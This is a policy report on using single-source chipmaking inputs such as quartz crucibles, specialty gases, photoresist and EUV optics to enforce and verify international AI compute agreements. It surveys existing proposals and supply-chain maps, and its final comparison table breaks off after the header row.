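# Single-source inputs to chip making as a means of enforcing and verifying AI agreements

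## How AI chips are made and what a compute agreement would need

Companies train and run AI models on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors for the large matrix calculations that such models consist of. Few factories can make these chips, and those factories depend on suppliers of silicon, gases, optics and parts, some of which have hardly any competitors. Several researchers have proposed using this dependence to support a compute agreement, meaning an agreement between states that limits or monitors the computing power ("compute") used for AI. Most of these proposals focus on the chips and the machines that make them. But some materials that advanced chips need also come mostly from one company or one town, and whoever controls such a material might be able to stop chip production, or at least count the chips being made.

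No state has run a regime of this kind, so all the evidence is indirect. Proposals, supply-chain maps, economic theory, measurement estimates and policy analysis give reasons to expect that controlling an input would work or fail. Past supply interruptions from earthquakes, floods, wars and export bans show how chipmakers coped, but none of them involved enforcing a compute agreement.

An upstream input is any material, gas, part or tool that chipmaking needs before or during fabrication. An input is *deep* upstream if it is at least two suppliers back from the fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Tracing one accelerator from raw materials to the server shows what these inputs are.

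### From quartz to a blank wafer

The silicon in a chip starts as quartz, which is silicon dioxide. Smelters heat it with carbon in an arc furnace to get silicon about 98 or 99 per cent pure, which is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for electronics. A polysilicon plant turns this silicon into a gas, distils the gas, and lets it break down on hot rods, where very pure silicon slowly builds up.

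Polysilicon is made up of many small crystals, but a chip needs a single one. The wafer maker therefore melts the polysilicon in a crucible at a little over 1,400 °C, dips in a seed crystal and draws it slowly upwards while turning it. The melt freezes onto the seed and continues its crystal pattern, forming a cylindrical ingot, 30 centimetres across for modern fabs. The wafer maker then saws the ingot into discs and polishes them. In ChinaTalk's *The Chemistry of Chips*, an interview about chipmaking materials, Carl Jackson, who has worked in specialty gases for more than 25 years, puts the purity of a wafer at "11 nines", or ten foreign atoms in a trillion.

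The crucible is also quartz, but of a much rarer grade. Molten silicon touches it for the whole pull and dissolves a little of its wall, so any metal in the crucible ends up in the crystal. Crucibles also crack as they cool, so wafer makers need a steady supply. The mine that digs the quartz sand is three suppliers back from the fab, behind the wafer maker and the crucible maker, and almost none of that sand becomes part of a chip.

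### Printing and building the circuit

A wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines inside the fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Much of this work is a single loop of steps that the fab repeats for each layer of the circuit.

The loop begins with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that the fab spreads over the wafer. Resist makers blend it from special polymers and from compounds that release acid when exposed to light, and they buy many of these ingredients from other chemical firms. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of one layer onto the resist from a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern at a larger scale. For the finest layers, the machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the machine directs it using only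 mirrors. The mask is also a mirror, made of glass that barely expands with heat and coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each. ASML buys the mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, so Zeiss is two steps up the supply chain from the fab.

Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light print the coarser layers. Their lasers use a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Air-separation plants, many of them beside steelworks, produce the neon.

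After printing, the fab washes away part of the resist and works on the silicon this exposes. Nearly all of this work uses gases. Jackson compares the wafer to the foundation of a skyscraper and says that gases build the 300 floors above it. Silane deposits silicon, gases containing fluorine etch material away, and arsenic, boron or phosphorus, fired into the wafer at high speed, changes how it conducts. Tungsten hexafluoride is used to make the microscopic connections inside advanced chips, according to a South China Morning Post report on Chinese export curbs. Every fab in the world uses helium for cooling. Jackson counts about 60 distinct chemicals per fab, and a fab in Taiwan gets most of them from at least four or five other countries.

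Hydrofluoric acid has a deep supply chain. It starts as fluorspar, a mineral mined at concentrations far too low for chip making. Chemical plants turn the fluorspar into hundreds of thousands of tonnes of industrial acid at 99.9 per cent purity, mostly for pharmaceuticals and other industries. Specialists then distil a small part of that volume to six, seven or eight nines of purity (99.9999 per cent or higher). Jackson says very few people can do this, so the bottleneck is the purification step, close to the fab. The mines and bulk chemical plants further back supply a much bigger market.

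A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that losing them would stop or greatly reduce output. It can occur at any depth in the supply chain. The order for tungsten seems to be the reverse of that for hydrofluoric acid. In *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026) found that tungsten hexafluoride gas was still available in July 2026 and that the deeper bottleneck was the tungsten feedstock used to make it.

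Fabs are reluctant to change materials. A machine's manufacturer normally writes its recipe, which specifies the materials and their purity, and guarantees results only for that recipe. The fab's engineers then improve the process, but try to change as little as possible. A new supplier, or a new grade from an existing one, must first pass qualification, the tests a fab runs before it accepts a material. Bazilian and colleagues say this takes 18 to 24 months for tungsten hexafluoride.

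That delay would give an embargo its force, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, a fab can do the tests ahead of time. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) lists prequalified second sources among the measures that would reduce China's leverage over American chipmaking, and the same preparation would weaken an embargo under a compute agreement. Second, Jackson says that customers keep demanding purer gases without evidence that their process needs them, so a fab that lost its usual supplier might find that a worse grade works tolerably well, though with more defective chips.

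### Memory, packaging and the server

A finished logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, must be combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make an accelerator. Memory makers produce HBM by stacking thinned memory dies and connecting them vertically. These dies come from separate fabs, which need their own wafers, resists and gases. Leading AI chips rely on a packaging process called CoWoS, in which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sets the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The assembly sits on a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board whose insulating film and glass cloth come from specialised firms further up the supply chain. A server maker then mounts the package on a larger printed circuit board. China makes roughly half the world's printed circuit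 boards, according to *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

Epoch AI, a research group that infers chip production from financial filings and analysts' reports, estimates that fabs make the logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipping. Anyone comparing wafers delivered with chips sold would have to allow for these lags.

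The step that most limits AI chip production differs between China and American chip designers. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) name logic, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks on Chinese AI chips, and judge logic fabrication to be the most limiting. American chip designers, who can buy from TSMC, ran short of packaging in late 2024 and of memory in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as less of a constraint for them in those years.

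Governments have paid less attention to the early parts of the AI supply chain than to the later ones. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and compares it with 117 policy and regulatory documents. The documents tend to mention elements at the end of the chain, such as language models and capital investment, and to leave out materials and packaging.

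### Why compute looked governable

Most later work on hardware and AI agreements starts from an argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). The paper credits Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018 but sets out the argument in full. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and governments have a poor record of stopping this. The United States, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is physical, and the paper identifies four properties that make it easier to govern.

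- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (the H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia) draws more than 25 megawatts, and a building with that much power and cooling is hard to overlook.
- It is excludable. A chip can only do one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect everyone else.
- It is quantifiable, since people can count chips and measure their speed.
- A concentrated industry makes it, with high barriers to entry and output that nobody can raise quickly. Sastry and colleagues think this strengthens the other three.

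They acknowledge that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it. They also concede that developers need less compute each year for the same performance, which makes compute "somewhat less governable".

That concession has become the main criticism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes it and calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to the whole approach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. Even the low end means that a limit on training has to keep coming down, and if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, control through hardware would no longer work. Barnett adds that developers may learn to spread training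 over many small clusters. Critics also object that models now gain ability from extra computation while they run, which a limit on training does not cover. *Beyond Training* (2026) sums up the emerging view that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but cannot support a regime on their own.

These criticisms concern what a given amount of compute can do. Advanced chips are still about as hard to make as they were. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported in May that new manufacturing capacity still takes years to build, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips. Barnett, despite the pessimistic title, expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

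However, the argument is about finished chips, and only part of it applies to inputs. A quartz company can refuse a delivery just as Nvidia can, but an inspector who weighs a drum of hydrofluoric acid learns very little about how much computing power it will help produce.

### Three tasks, and where inputs fit

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that if anyone has enough hardware to break the agreement, that hardware must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks.

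- Keep monitored chips within the rules. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements check what the chips are doing, and if all else fails somebody cuts the electricity.
- Keep new chips from escaping monitoring. Inspectors follow each chip from the fab through packaging to its place in a monitored data centre, and halt any fab whose output they cannot follow.
- Find hidden chips, the ones that existed before the agreement and that their owners did not declare.

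Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the permitted amount of compute shrinks. Without deliberate concealment, facilities with the power of 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable, but much smaller ones look like any other air-conditioned building. Controls on upstream inputs can do almost nothing about this, because the world's existing frontier AI chips (20.2 million, by the Epoch AI count their paper uses) will keep working whatever happens to the supply of quartz.

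Controls on inputs mainly affect the production of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider controlling that production a solvable problem today, because so few companies make advanced logic, HBM and EUV machines that states could stop production altogether if necessary. They see a secret fab as the gap. Nobody could build one for frontier AI chips now, but a smaller and cruder fab might be enough if a violation came to require less and cheaper compute. Such a fab would still need wafers, resist and dozens of gases, so controlling materials might help. Their catalogue of measures from eight proposals includes export controls on fab equipment but has no entry for materials. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) briefly lists restrictions on material inputs, with silicon wafers as its example.

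Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They do not model how the United States and China would check on each other or what would happen after someone detected a violation.

### Denial, material accounting and specificity

A state could use an upstream input to enforce an agreement through denial, which means withholding the input to stop or punish chip production. It could also use the input to verify an agreement through material accounting, in which inspectors look for undeclared production by comparing what a plant received, used, shipped and still holds.

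Suppose a fab starts the quarter with 10,000 blank wafers, receives 50,000 more, and reports that it processed 48,000 and has 9,000 left. It should have 12,000 left, so 3,000 are missing. A wafer holds roughly sixty dies the size of an H100's, so the missing wafers could have become about 180,000 such dies, before defects. The wafers could also have broken or been used in unrecorded test runs, so an inspector would need to know how many a fab normally loses in these ways.

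Denial works only if the target cannot buy elsewhere, so it needs a chokepoint and a long substitution time. Substitution time is how long buyers take to replace a lost supplier through other sources, other materials, recycling or lower use. Accounting can work even with five suppliers if all five share their records, but the amount of material used per chip has to be fairly predictable. The two methods also conflict, because once a supplier stops delivering to a plant, its delivery records can no longer be used to track what the plant is doing.

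Both depend on specificity, the share of an input that goes into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. The explorer gives about 11 per cent for logic and 80 to 85 per cent for packaging after TSMC expanded. Both counts leave out every other designer, so the true specificity is somewhat higher.

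The share of an input that goes to AI chips probably drops sharply further upstream. Silane and helium are used to make every kind of chip, and most hydrofluoric acid is used outside chip making. An embargo on such a material would hurt phone makers and carmakers as well as the violator, and a modest run of secret accelerators would use too little of it to stand out in delivery records. Purified grades work better than raw ones because their buyers are mostly chipmakers. The best candidates may be materials specific to stacking memory or to advanced packaging, where an input could be two or three suppliers back and still go mostly to AI.

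## Proposals to enforce AI agreements through the chip supply chain

The idea of slowing AI by regulating chip factories goes back at least to 2012, when the essayist Gwern wrote *Slowing Moore's Law*. Gwern argued that a body such as the UN Security Council could regulate chip factories to slow Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The essay was mainly about brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. This would take enormous computing power, and some people saw it as a threat to human survival. Slower hardware would make it more likely that AI written from scratch arrived before brain emulation. Gwern tried to show only that slowing Moore's law was feasible, not that it would be good.

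The essay compares the chip industry to a bow tie, with a few fabs as the knot. Many skills, resources and tools go into the fabs, and their chips go into many different products, so a regulator has the most leverage at the fabs. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing at the time. Twenty manufacturers made chips at the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five did at 22 and 20 nanometres.

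Gwern argues that cost keeps fabs large, in response to the concern that regulation might scatter production among smaller ones. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and Intel's next large one was projected to cost over $10 billion. Smaller fabs would make more expensive chips, which would slow progress as the regulator intended. Gwern admits that higher prices would also hurt poorer countries and makers of cheap devices. The industry has stayed concentrated since then, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC now makes almost all advanced logic chips.

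ASML is the clearest exception to the bow tie model, in which suppliers outnumber fabs and a regulator would therefore lose leverage by going upstream from the fabs. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022) suggested using ASML to regulate AI. He argues that a lab that takes precautions, such as keeping its systems off the internet, loses ground to one that doesn't. A national law could solve this domestically, but less careful companies in China might then win the race. China has its own fabs and chip designers, so losing access to Taiwanese fabs would not stop it. But it has no EUV machines, which took ASML 17 years and $9 billion to develop.

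By 2025 some commentators were arguing that the European Union could use this leverage alone. ASML and Zeiss are both in the EU, so it could halt exports of both the machines and the mirrors. Chip production would continue at first because the machines already sold would keep running, but it is unclear how long they could run without ASML's parts and engineers. The Dutch government already requires permits for exports of EUV machines, so in practice a ban would depend on its cooperation.

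### Agreements led by the United States and China

Most of the detailed proposals rely on an agreement between the two leading AI powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such an agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

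An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore have to enforce the limit in countries that have not signed the agreement.

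Under the proposed agreement, members would have their new chips tracked from production onwards, while outsiders would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. If the controls failed, members could turn to sanctions and visa bans, and then to other ways of disrupting a project. An overview of the agreement lists export controls on "chip manufacturing inputs", but the accompanying text mentions only equipment.

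Advocates of such a treaty would also monitor production, starting with HBM, logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, and adding EUV machines as the key input. They would let members buy AI chips fairly freely but be stricter about chipmaking equipment, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer. The risk is that a country could join, build up its own chip industry with the other members' help, and then leave. If monitoring proved unworkable, they would ban new AI chips altogether, though inspectors would still have to check that fabs weren't making them.

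The forecasting group AI Futures Project set out a newer proposal, Plan A, in a detailed scenario called *AI 2040*. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. The planners think they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

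Alexander calls control over new chips the easy part. The two governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors into the factories to check. Enforcement would rely on the chips themselves. Either country would eventually be able to use cryptographic software to halt the chips in any data centre, with cruder kill switches until that software is ready. Alexander's summary does not discuss the materials that chip factories use.

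In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers critics who think regulating AI chips would require mass surveillance. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. American makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax already work under similar rules. Alexander guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent and that chipmaking would go from being about as regulated as the average American industry to being one of the most regulated. The United States introduced some comparable rules in January 2026, as part of a policy that lets companies sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify who their customers are, and an outside laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

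### Proposals that reach materials

The campaign group PauseAI wants an international ban on creating superintelligence. Its *Building the Pause Button* goes further upstream, listing chokepoints from chip designers back to Zeiss optics, photoresist and silicon wafers. It names four leading photoresist makers (three Japanese and one American) and three wafer makers (Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic). It also notes that ASML's machines contain remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan.

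PauseAI suggests that governments could press companies at these chokepoints to keep their products out of dangerous training runs. But a photoresist maker can't tell which chips a fab will make with its product, let alone which models will run on them. It could refuse to supply a fab, or it could report what it delivers. PauseAI's five recommendations to governments include neither measure, and instead cover chip firmware, licensing, a survey of existing chips and tamper-proof hardware.

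*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper from the same project, fills much of this gap. It proposes an international register of critical components, which it divides into three tiers.

- The first covers the main tools and design software, including EUV machines, Zeiss optics and the lasers in lithography machines.
- The second covers components and consumables: photomasks and the blank plates they start as, pure gases such as tungsten hexafluoride and disilane, specialty photoresists, and quartz and silicon carbide parts for process chambers.
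- The third covers equipment for advanced packaging and HBM.

Companies would declare their transfers of these items, and inspectors would visit both suppliers and fabs. If they found an undeclared transfer, or stocks that did not match the records, the oversight body could deny the offender further supplies, put export controls on it and coordinate sanctions. The body would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks nuclear material, or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The chemical weapons model seems closer, since that treaty also covers ingredients with ordinary industrial uses.

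Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose production quotas for AI chips, based partly on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography tools, rare earths or design software.

The paper gives little detail on how to track materials. It suggests barcodes and radio tags for physical parts, which would work for a mask blank but not for a gas once the fab has used it. It also cites the American law on conflict minerals, under which companies investigate where their tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold come from. That law is a precedent for tracing a material back to its source, but inspectors looking for secret chips would have to trace it forwards and judge whether the declared output accounts for what the fab used. The published examples leave out quartz crucibles, although the register includes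 quartz parts for process chambers. This may not be deliberate, since the paper presents its list as open to additions.

Some advocates of a halt would dismantle the compute supply chain. Governments would shut down advanced fabs and get rid of existing AI chips, compensating the companies and paying a premium to people who handed in undeclared chips. Proponents list the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply the very pure quartz for crucibles, among the sites governments could close. Closing the mines would deny chip makers a basic raw material, which would affect ordinary electronics as well as AI.

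Dismantling also makes hidden chips more dangerous. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage when others are running large, monitored AI projects, but the owner might gain a decisive lead if everyone else has given up advanced computing for a decade or more. Supporters of dismantling can reply that rebuilding a fab is harder to conceal than improving an algorithm.

### Why most proposals stop at tools and chips

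Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and list eleven measures for keeping new chips under control. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and three include fab inspections. Only two include export controls on fab equipment, and the same two include caps on chip production.

The lack of a category for materials is surprising, because the register of gases, resists and quartz parts comes from one of the eight proposals, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both that proposal and the comparison. The comparison groups similar policies together, so it may count the register under a broader category. It also gives that proposal no mark for fab inspections or a chip location registry, though the proposal includes both. A blank in the comparison is therefore weak evidence that a proposal leaves something out. Still, materials seem to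 be a marginal idea in this literature.

One reason Koopmanschap and Barten give for concentrating on later stages is that so few companies are involved that states could track every new chip, or halt production if they couldn't. They don't treat secret fabs as an urgent problem, because such a fab would be larger and easier to find than a secret data centre capable of the same violation, so the search for hidden data centres would fail first. To strengthen controls on fabs, they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment.

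Advocates of monitoring production also argue that inspectors can recognise a finished AI chip. Its large amount of HBM and its circuits for matrix calculations distinguish it from a phone chip, even if both come from the same production line. Controls on AI chips therefore need not disrupt much other trade.

Two further reasons are inferences that do not appear in these proposals. First, controls on materials could not be as narrow, because most of the materials also have other uses. Second, if inspectors are already inside a fab counting wafers and chips, monitoring its materials adds only a cross-check. Material controls would add most where inspectors have no access, such as in a country outside the agreement or at an undeclared fab.

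The worry that countries might join, build fabs and then leave is also a reason to control materials. A country that has bought an EUV machine can use it for years, but it has to keep buying resist and gases. Selling materials to a member is therefore less risky than selling it machines, and withholding materials could affect machines it already owns, which a ban on new lithography machines can't do. How quickly this worked would depend on the country's stockpiles and alternative suppliers, and the proposals above include no estimates of either.

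### Who would have to consent

Denial and accounting require consent from different governments. The Dutch government can refuse an export permit without asking the buyer, but an inspector needs China's permission to check the stocks in a Chinese fab. Supplier records would allow partial accounting without China's help. Japan could count the resist that its companies ship to China, but it would not know how much the fabs had used or still held.

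The table lists what each proposal would need. "Chip accounting" means tracking finished or partly finished chips, not materials. An asterisk marks entries inferred from the proposal or current law.

| Proposal | Furthest point upstream | Denial or accounting | Who would act | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Fabs | Neither; direct regulation | A body such as the UN Security Council | The Council's veto-holding members* |
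| Yglesias | EUV machines | Denial* | The Dutch government* | The Netherlands* |
| European export halt | Zeiss optics | Denial | The EU, with the Dutch and German governments* | The exporting states, not the buyers |
| Scher and colleagues | Chipmaking equipment | Chip accounting for members, denial for outsiders | A council of the United States and China | Both countries, then as many others as possible |
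| AI Futures Project | Fabs | Chip accounting, with a means of halting chips | The United States and China | Both countries |
| PauseAI | Wafers and photoresist | Denial, through pressure on suppliers* | Governments, perhaps with an international institution | Parties to an international agreement |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Gases, photoresist and quartz parts | Both | A treaty body or a group of chipmaking states | Supplier states, and the host state for fab inspections* |
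| Dismantling the supply chain | Quartz mines | Permanent denial, with checks on compliance | National governments | The United States and China at least |

The American-Chinese plans have a weakness, because many of the chokepoints are in Europe, Taiwan and South Korea. Scher and colleagues allow for this by letting the council admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Alexander is less concerned, arguing that the important chip companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Under Alexander's plan, other countries would get benefits for following the rules but little real vote, and Alexander describes including them as a nice gesture rather than a necessity.

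That may be true of a limit that Washington and Beijing both want to enforce on others, but it is less convincing if one of them breaks the agreement. If China cheated, the Netherlands and Japan could cut off its supplies, as they already do in part under export controls. They would have to act against an ally if the United States cheated, and China has no comparable leverage over them. China might therefore see the denial of EUV machines or Japanese resist as a penalty that only it would face.

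Materials from far upstream in chip making could make the two countries' power somewhat more even, since China controls some of them, including much of the tungsten supply chain. But each country could also use its materials as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute, and both have reason to reduce their dependence on the other. A halt mechanism inside the chips, as in Plan A, gives the two sides the same power more directly. But it can't stop a fab from making chips without the mechanism, so the fabs would still need auditors.

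### Whether chip production matters enough

Some critics think policy on chip production matters much less than these proposals assume. They argue that if AI advances very fast, it is already too late for such policy to work, because new fabs take years to build and the chips that will decide the outcome are already in production or on order. If AI advances slowly, they expect chips to end up wherever people can make the most money from them. A ban would then work like a tax, raising the price without stopping the trade, just as sanctions have failed to keep Russian oil off the market. Companies can also rent chips in another country, so most of the benefit would go to whoever uses AI best.

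Defenders of chip controls reply that this leaves out the middle case, in which the next five or ten years are decisive. Designing an AI chip takes about two years and building a fab about two to five, so decisions made now could still affect who has computing power in that period. They also reject the comparison with oil, because many countries produce oil, while only one company makes EUV machines and one company makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. One critic who debated the point conceded that chip export controls probably matter, but remained doubtful about policies to move production between countries.

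Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The critics are right that smugglers can evade a sales ban on a large scale when the goods are small and valuable. But the controls also left China with less computing power than it wanted; otherwise smuggling on this scale would not have been profitable.

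These were also chips that TSMC had made legally for Nvidia and that were diverted after leaving the fab. Tracking each chip to its data centre might have stopped this, but better controls on wafers or gases would not have, because TSMC was entitled to all the materials it used. A worldwide cap on chip production would be harder to evade by smuggling than a ban on sales to one country, because smuggling only moves chips that have already been made. But a cap would also raise the price of AI chips, and so increase the reward for running a secret fab or buying materials for one.

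## Supply-chain maps: which inputs depend on one or a few suppliers

A government that wants to withhold or keep count of a material needs to know who makes it. Supply-chain maps list the inputs to chipmaking and the countries or companies that supply each one. The maps are broadly consistent in showing that China produces most of the raw materials, and that firms in Japan, Europe, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan turn them into most of the refined products that advanced fabs buy. But they include little information on how quickly a fab could change supplier, or how much of an input ends up in AI chips.

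### How researchers make the maps

A common starting point is *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Its researchers collected market shares by hand from company websites, industry groups and market-research firms. The data are public in the *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset*, which is maintained by an observatory called ETO. According to the dataset's documentation, most of the figures describe 2019 or earlier, and some come from vendors that do not fully disclose their methods. ETO updated company information in 2022 but not the market shares.

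Most of these shares are for countries rather than firms, which can make a market look more concentrated than it is. CSET puts Japan's share of photoresist at 90 per cent, but names five Japanese firms that make it. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. If one firm held the 90 per cent, the index would be at least 8,100. If five firms split it evenly, they would contribute 1,620 and the rest of the market at most 100. The total would be just below 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. The real split is surely less even, so the true index is higher. A fab that lost one Japanese supplier could still turn to four others, but the Japanese government could cut off most of the world's photoresist.

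Customs records are more recent than market-research figures and show where goods were shipped from. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports, from such records, that the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to those three places. The international customs code puts helium, neon, krypton and xenon under one heading, so trade figures at that level can't separate a neon shortage from a helium shortage. One of the databases in Epoch AI's *AI chips* combines customs records for finished accelerators with data on domestic production. It estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

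Customs records are less useful for the parts inside an accelerator, which may never cross a border under their own name. Epoch AI therefore works backwards from company filings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes three steps: estimate how many chips each designer made, convert these into the components they required, and divide by the world's supply of each component. Suppose a designer made a million accelerators in a quarter, each with two logic dies. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 75 per cent of them work, the designer used

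2,000,000 ÷ (60 × 0.75) ≈ 44,000 wafers.

If the world's fabs produced 450,000 such wafers in that quarter, the designer's share was about 10 per cent. But if only 60 per cent of the dies worked, its share was over 12 per cent. Fabs rarely publish these yields, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions and reports a range.

By this method, the four designers that Epoch AI tracks accounted for only about 62 per cent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024. The gap fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of American export controls. This match is encouraging for material accounting because the estimates came from public data. However, the gap also includes any errors in the model. Epoch AI had the reports to compare it with, but an inspector who had only the gap could not have told whether it came from stockpiling or model error.

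Interviews cover unpublished details, such as a gas plant's spare capacity, but they depend on one person's knowledge. Much of the public detail on chipmaking gases comes from Carl Jackson. He gave the ChinaTalk interview and wrote AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* with the historian Chris Miller, so the two works don't independently confirm each other.

### What the maps found

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats a 2021 count of at least 50 points in the supply chain where one region held more than 65 per cent of the world market. This is a low threshold for a chokepoint, since several competing firms in other regions might still hold a third of the market.

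Raw material production is more lopsided, according to CSET. In 2019 China produced 95.7 per cent of the world's primary low-grade gallium, 83.6 per cent of its tungsten, 82 per cent of its magnesium and 64 per cent of its silicon. The United States produced no gallium or tungsten. For most other raw materials, the United States and its allies together had a sizeable share.

The pattern reversed for products made from these materials. Chinese firms held less than 5 per cent of the markets for photoresists, photomasks and polishing materials, and less than 1 per cent of the market for 300-millimetre wafers. They could supply only 12 per cent of the 300-millimetre wafers that Chinese chipmakers needed. CSET named these wafers, photomasks and photoresists as China's main chokepoints in materials.

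CSET's companion policy paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), uses "chokepoint" to mean an input that advanced chips need and that China can get only from the United States and its allies. An input with a dozen suppliers can qualify if all of them are in those countries. Such a chokepoint works only against China, and only while those countries act together. A compute agreement that also had to restrain the United States would need a different list of inputs.

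The CSET map is most out of date on gases. It had no figure for China's share of electronic gases, and its chart of raw materials left gases out. Khan reported that only 8 per cent of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies had gone to equipment and materials. Jackson told ChinaTalk that about $120 billion has now gone into the whole Chinese chip industry, including its suppliers, and that China can make almost all of the 60 or so gases a fab uses. Helium is the main exception, because Chinese natural gas contains very little of it. Western control of gases has therefore largely disappeared since the 2019 map, which makes it a weak basis for an agreement.

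AEI calls gases and chemicals the part of the chip supply chain that has received the least attention. It values the specialty gas and chemical business at roughly $5 billion a year, supplying a chip industry worth $1 trillion. The amount spent on an input is a poor guide to its importance. Jackson says a fab may spend only $100,000 a year on some gas and still be unable to run without it. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), just over 5 per cent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers originates in China. That figure is hard to interpret for the same reason, since those supplies could be the easiest to replace or the hardest.

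Liu and Turobov cover a much wider field, including data, finance and talent as well as chips, across 47 countries and territories. They record whether a country takes part in each of their 137 elements, and they count several firms in one country as a single position. Their map is therefore useful for finding which governments would have a say over an input, but it doesn't show whether the input comes from one company. Government policy neglects more than materials. A third of the elements appear in none of the policy documents they reviewed, and four elements, including public subsidies and technical standards, account for a third of all references. Qatar's policies emphasise data, although the country is one of the world's main sources of helium.

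The inputs most specific to AI chips are used late in production. Epoch AI lists three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and TSMC as doing nearly all CoWoS packaging. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the four designers' AI chips. No map gives comparable figures for the materials that go into HBM or packaging, though those materials may be the best candidates for control.

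### The main inputs compared

The table lists the inputs most often discussed as chokepoints. Entries without a named source are general industry knowledge, and "unknown" means the report has no figure from a named source. The specificity ratings are judgements based on what else each input is used for.

| Input | Leading suppliers and latest share | Where they produce | Known substitutes | Qualification time | Specificity to AI chips |
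|---|---|---|---|---|---|
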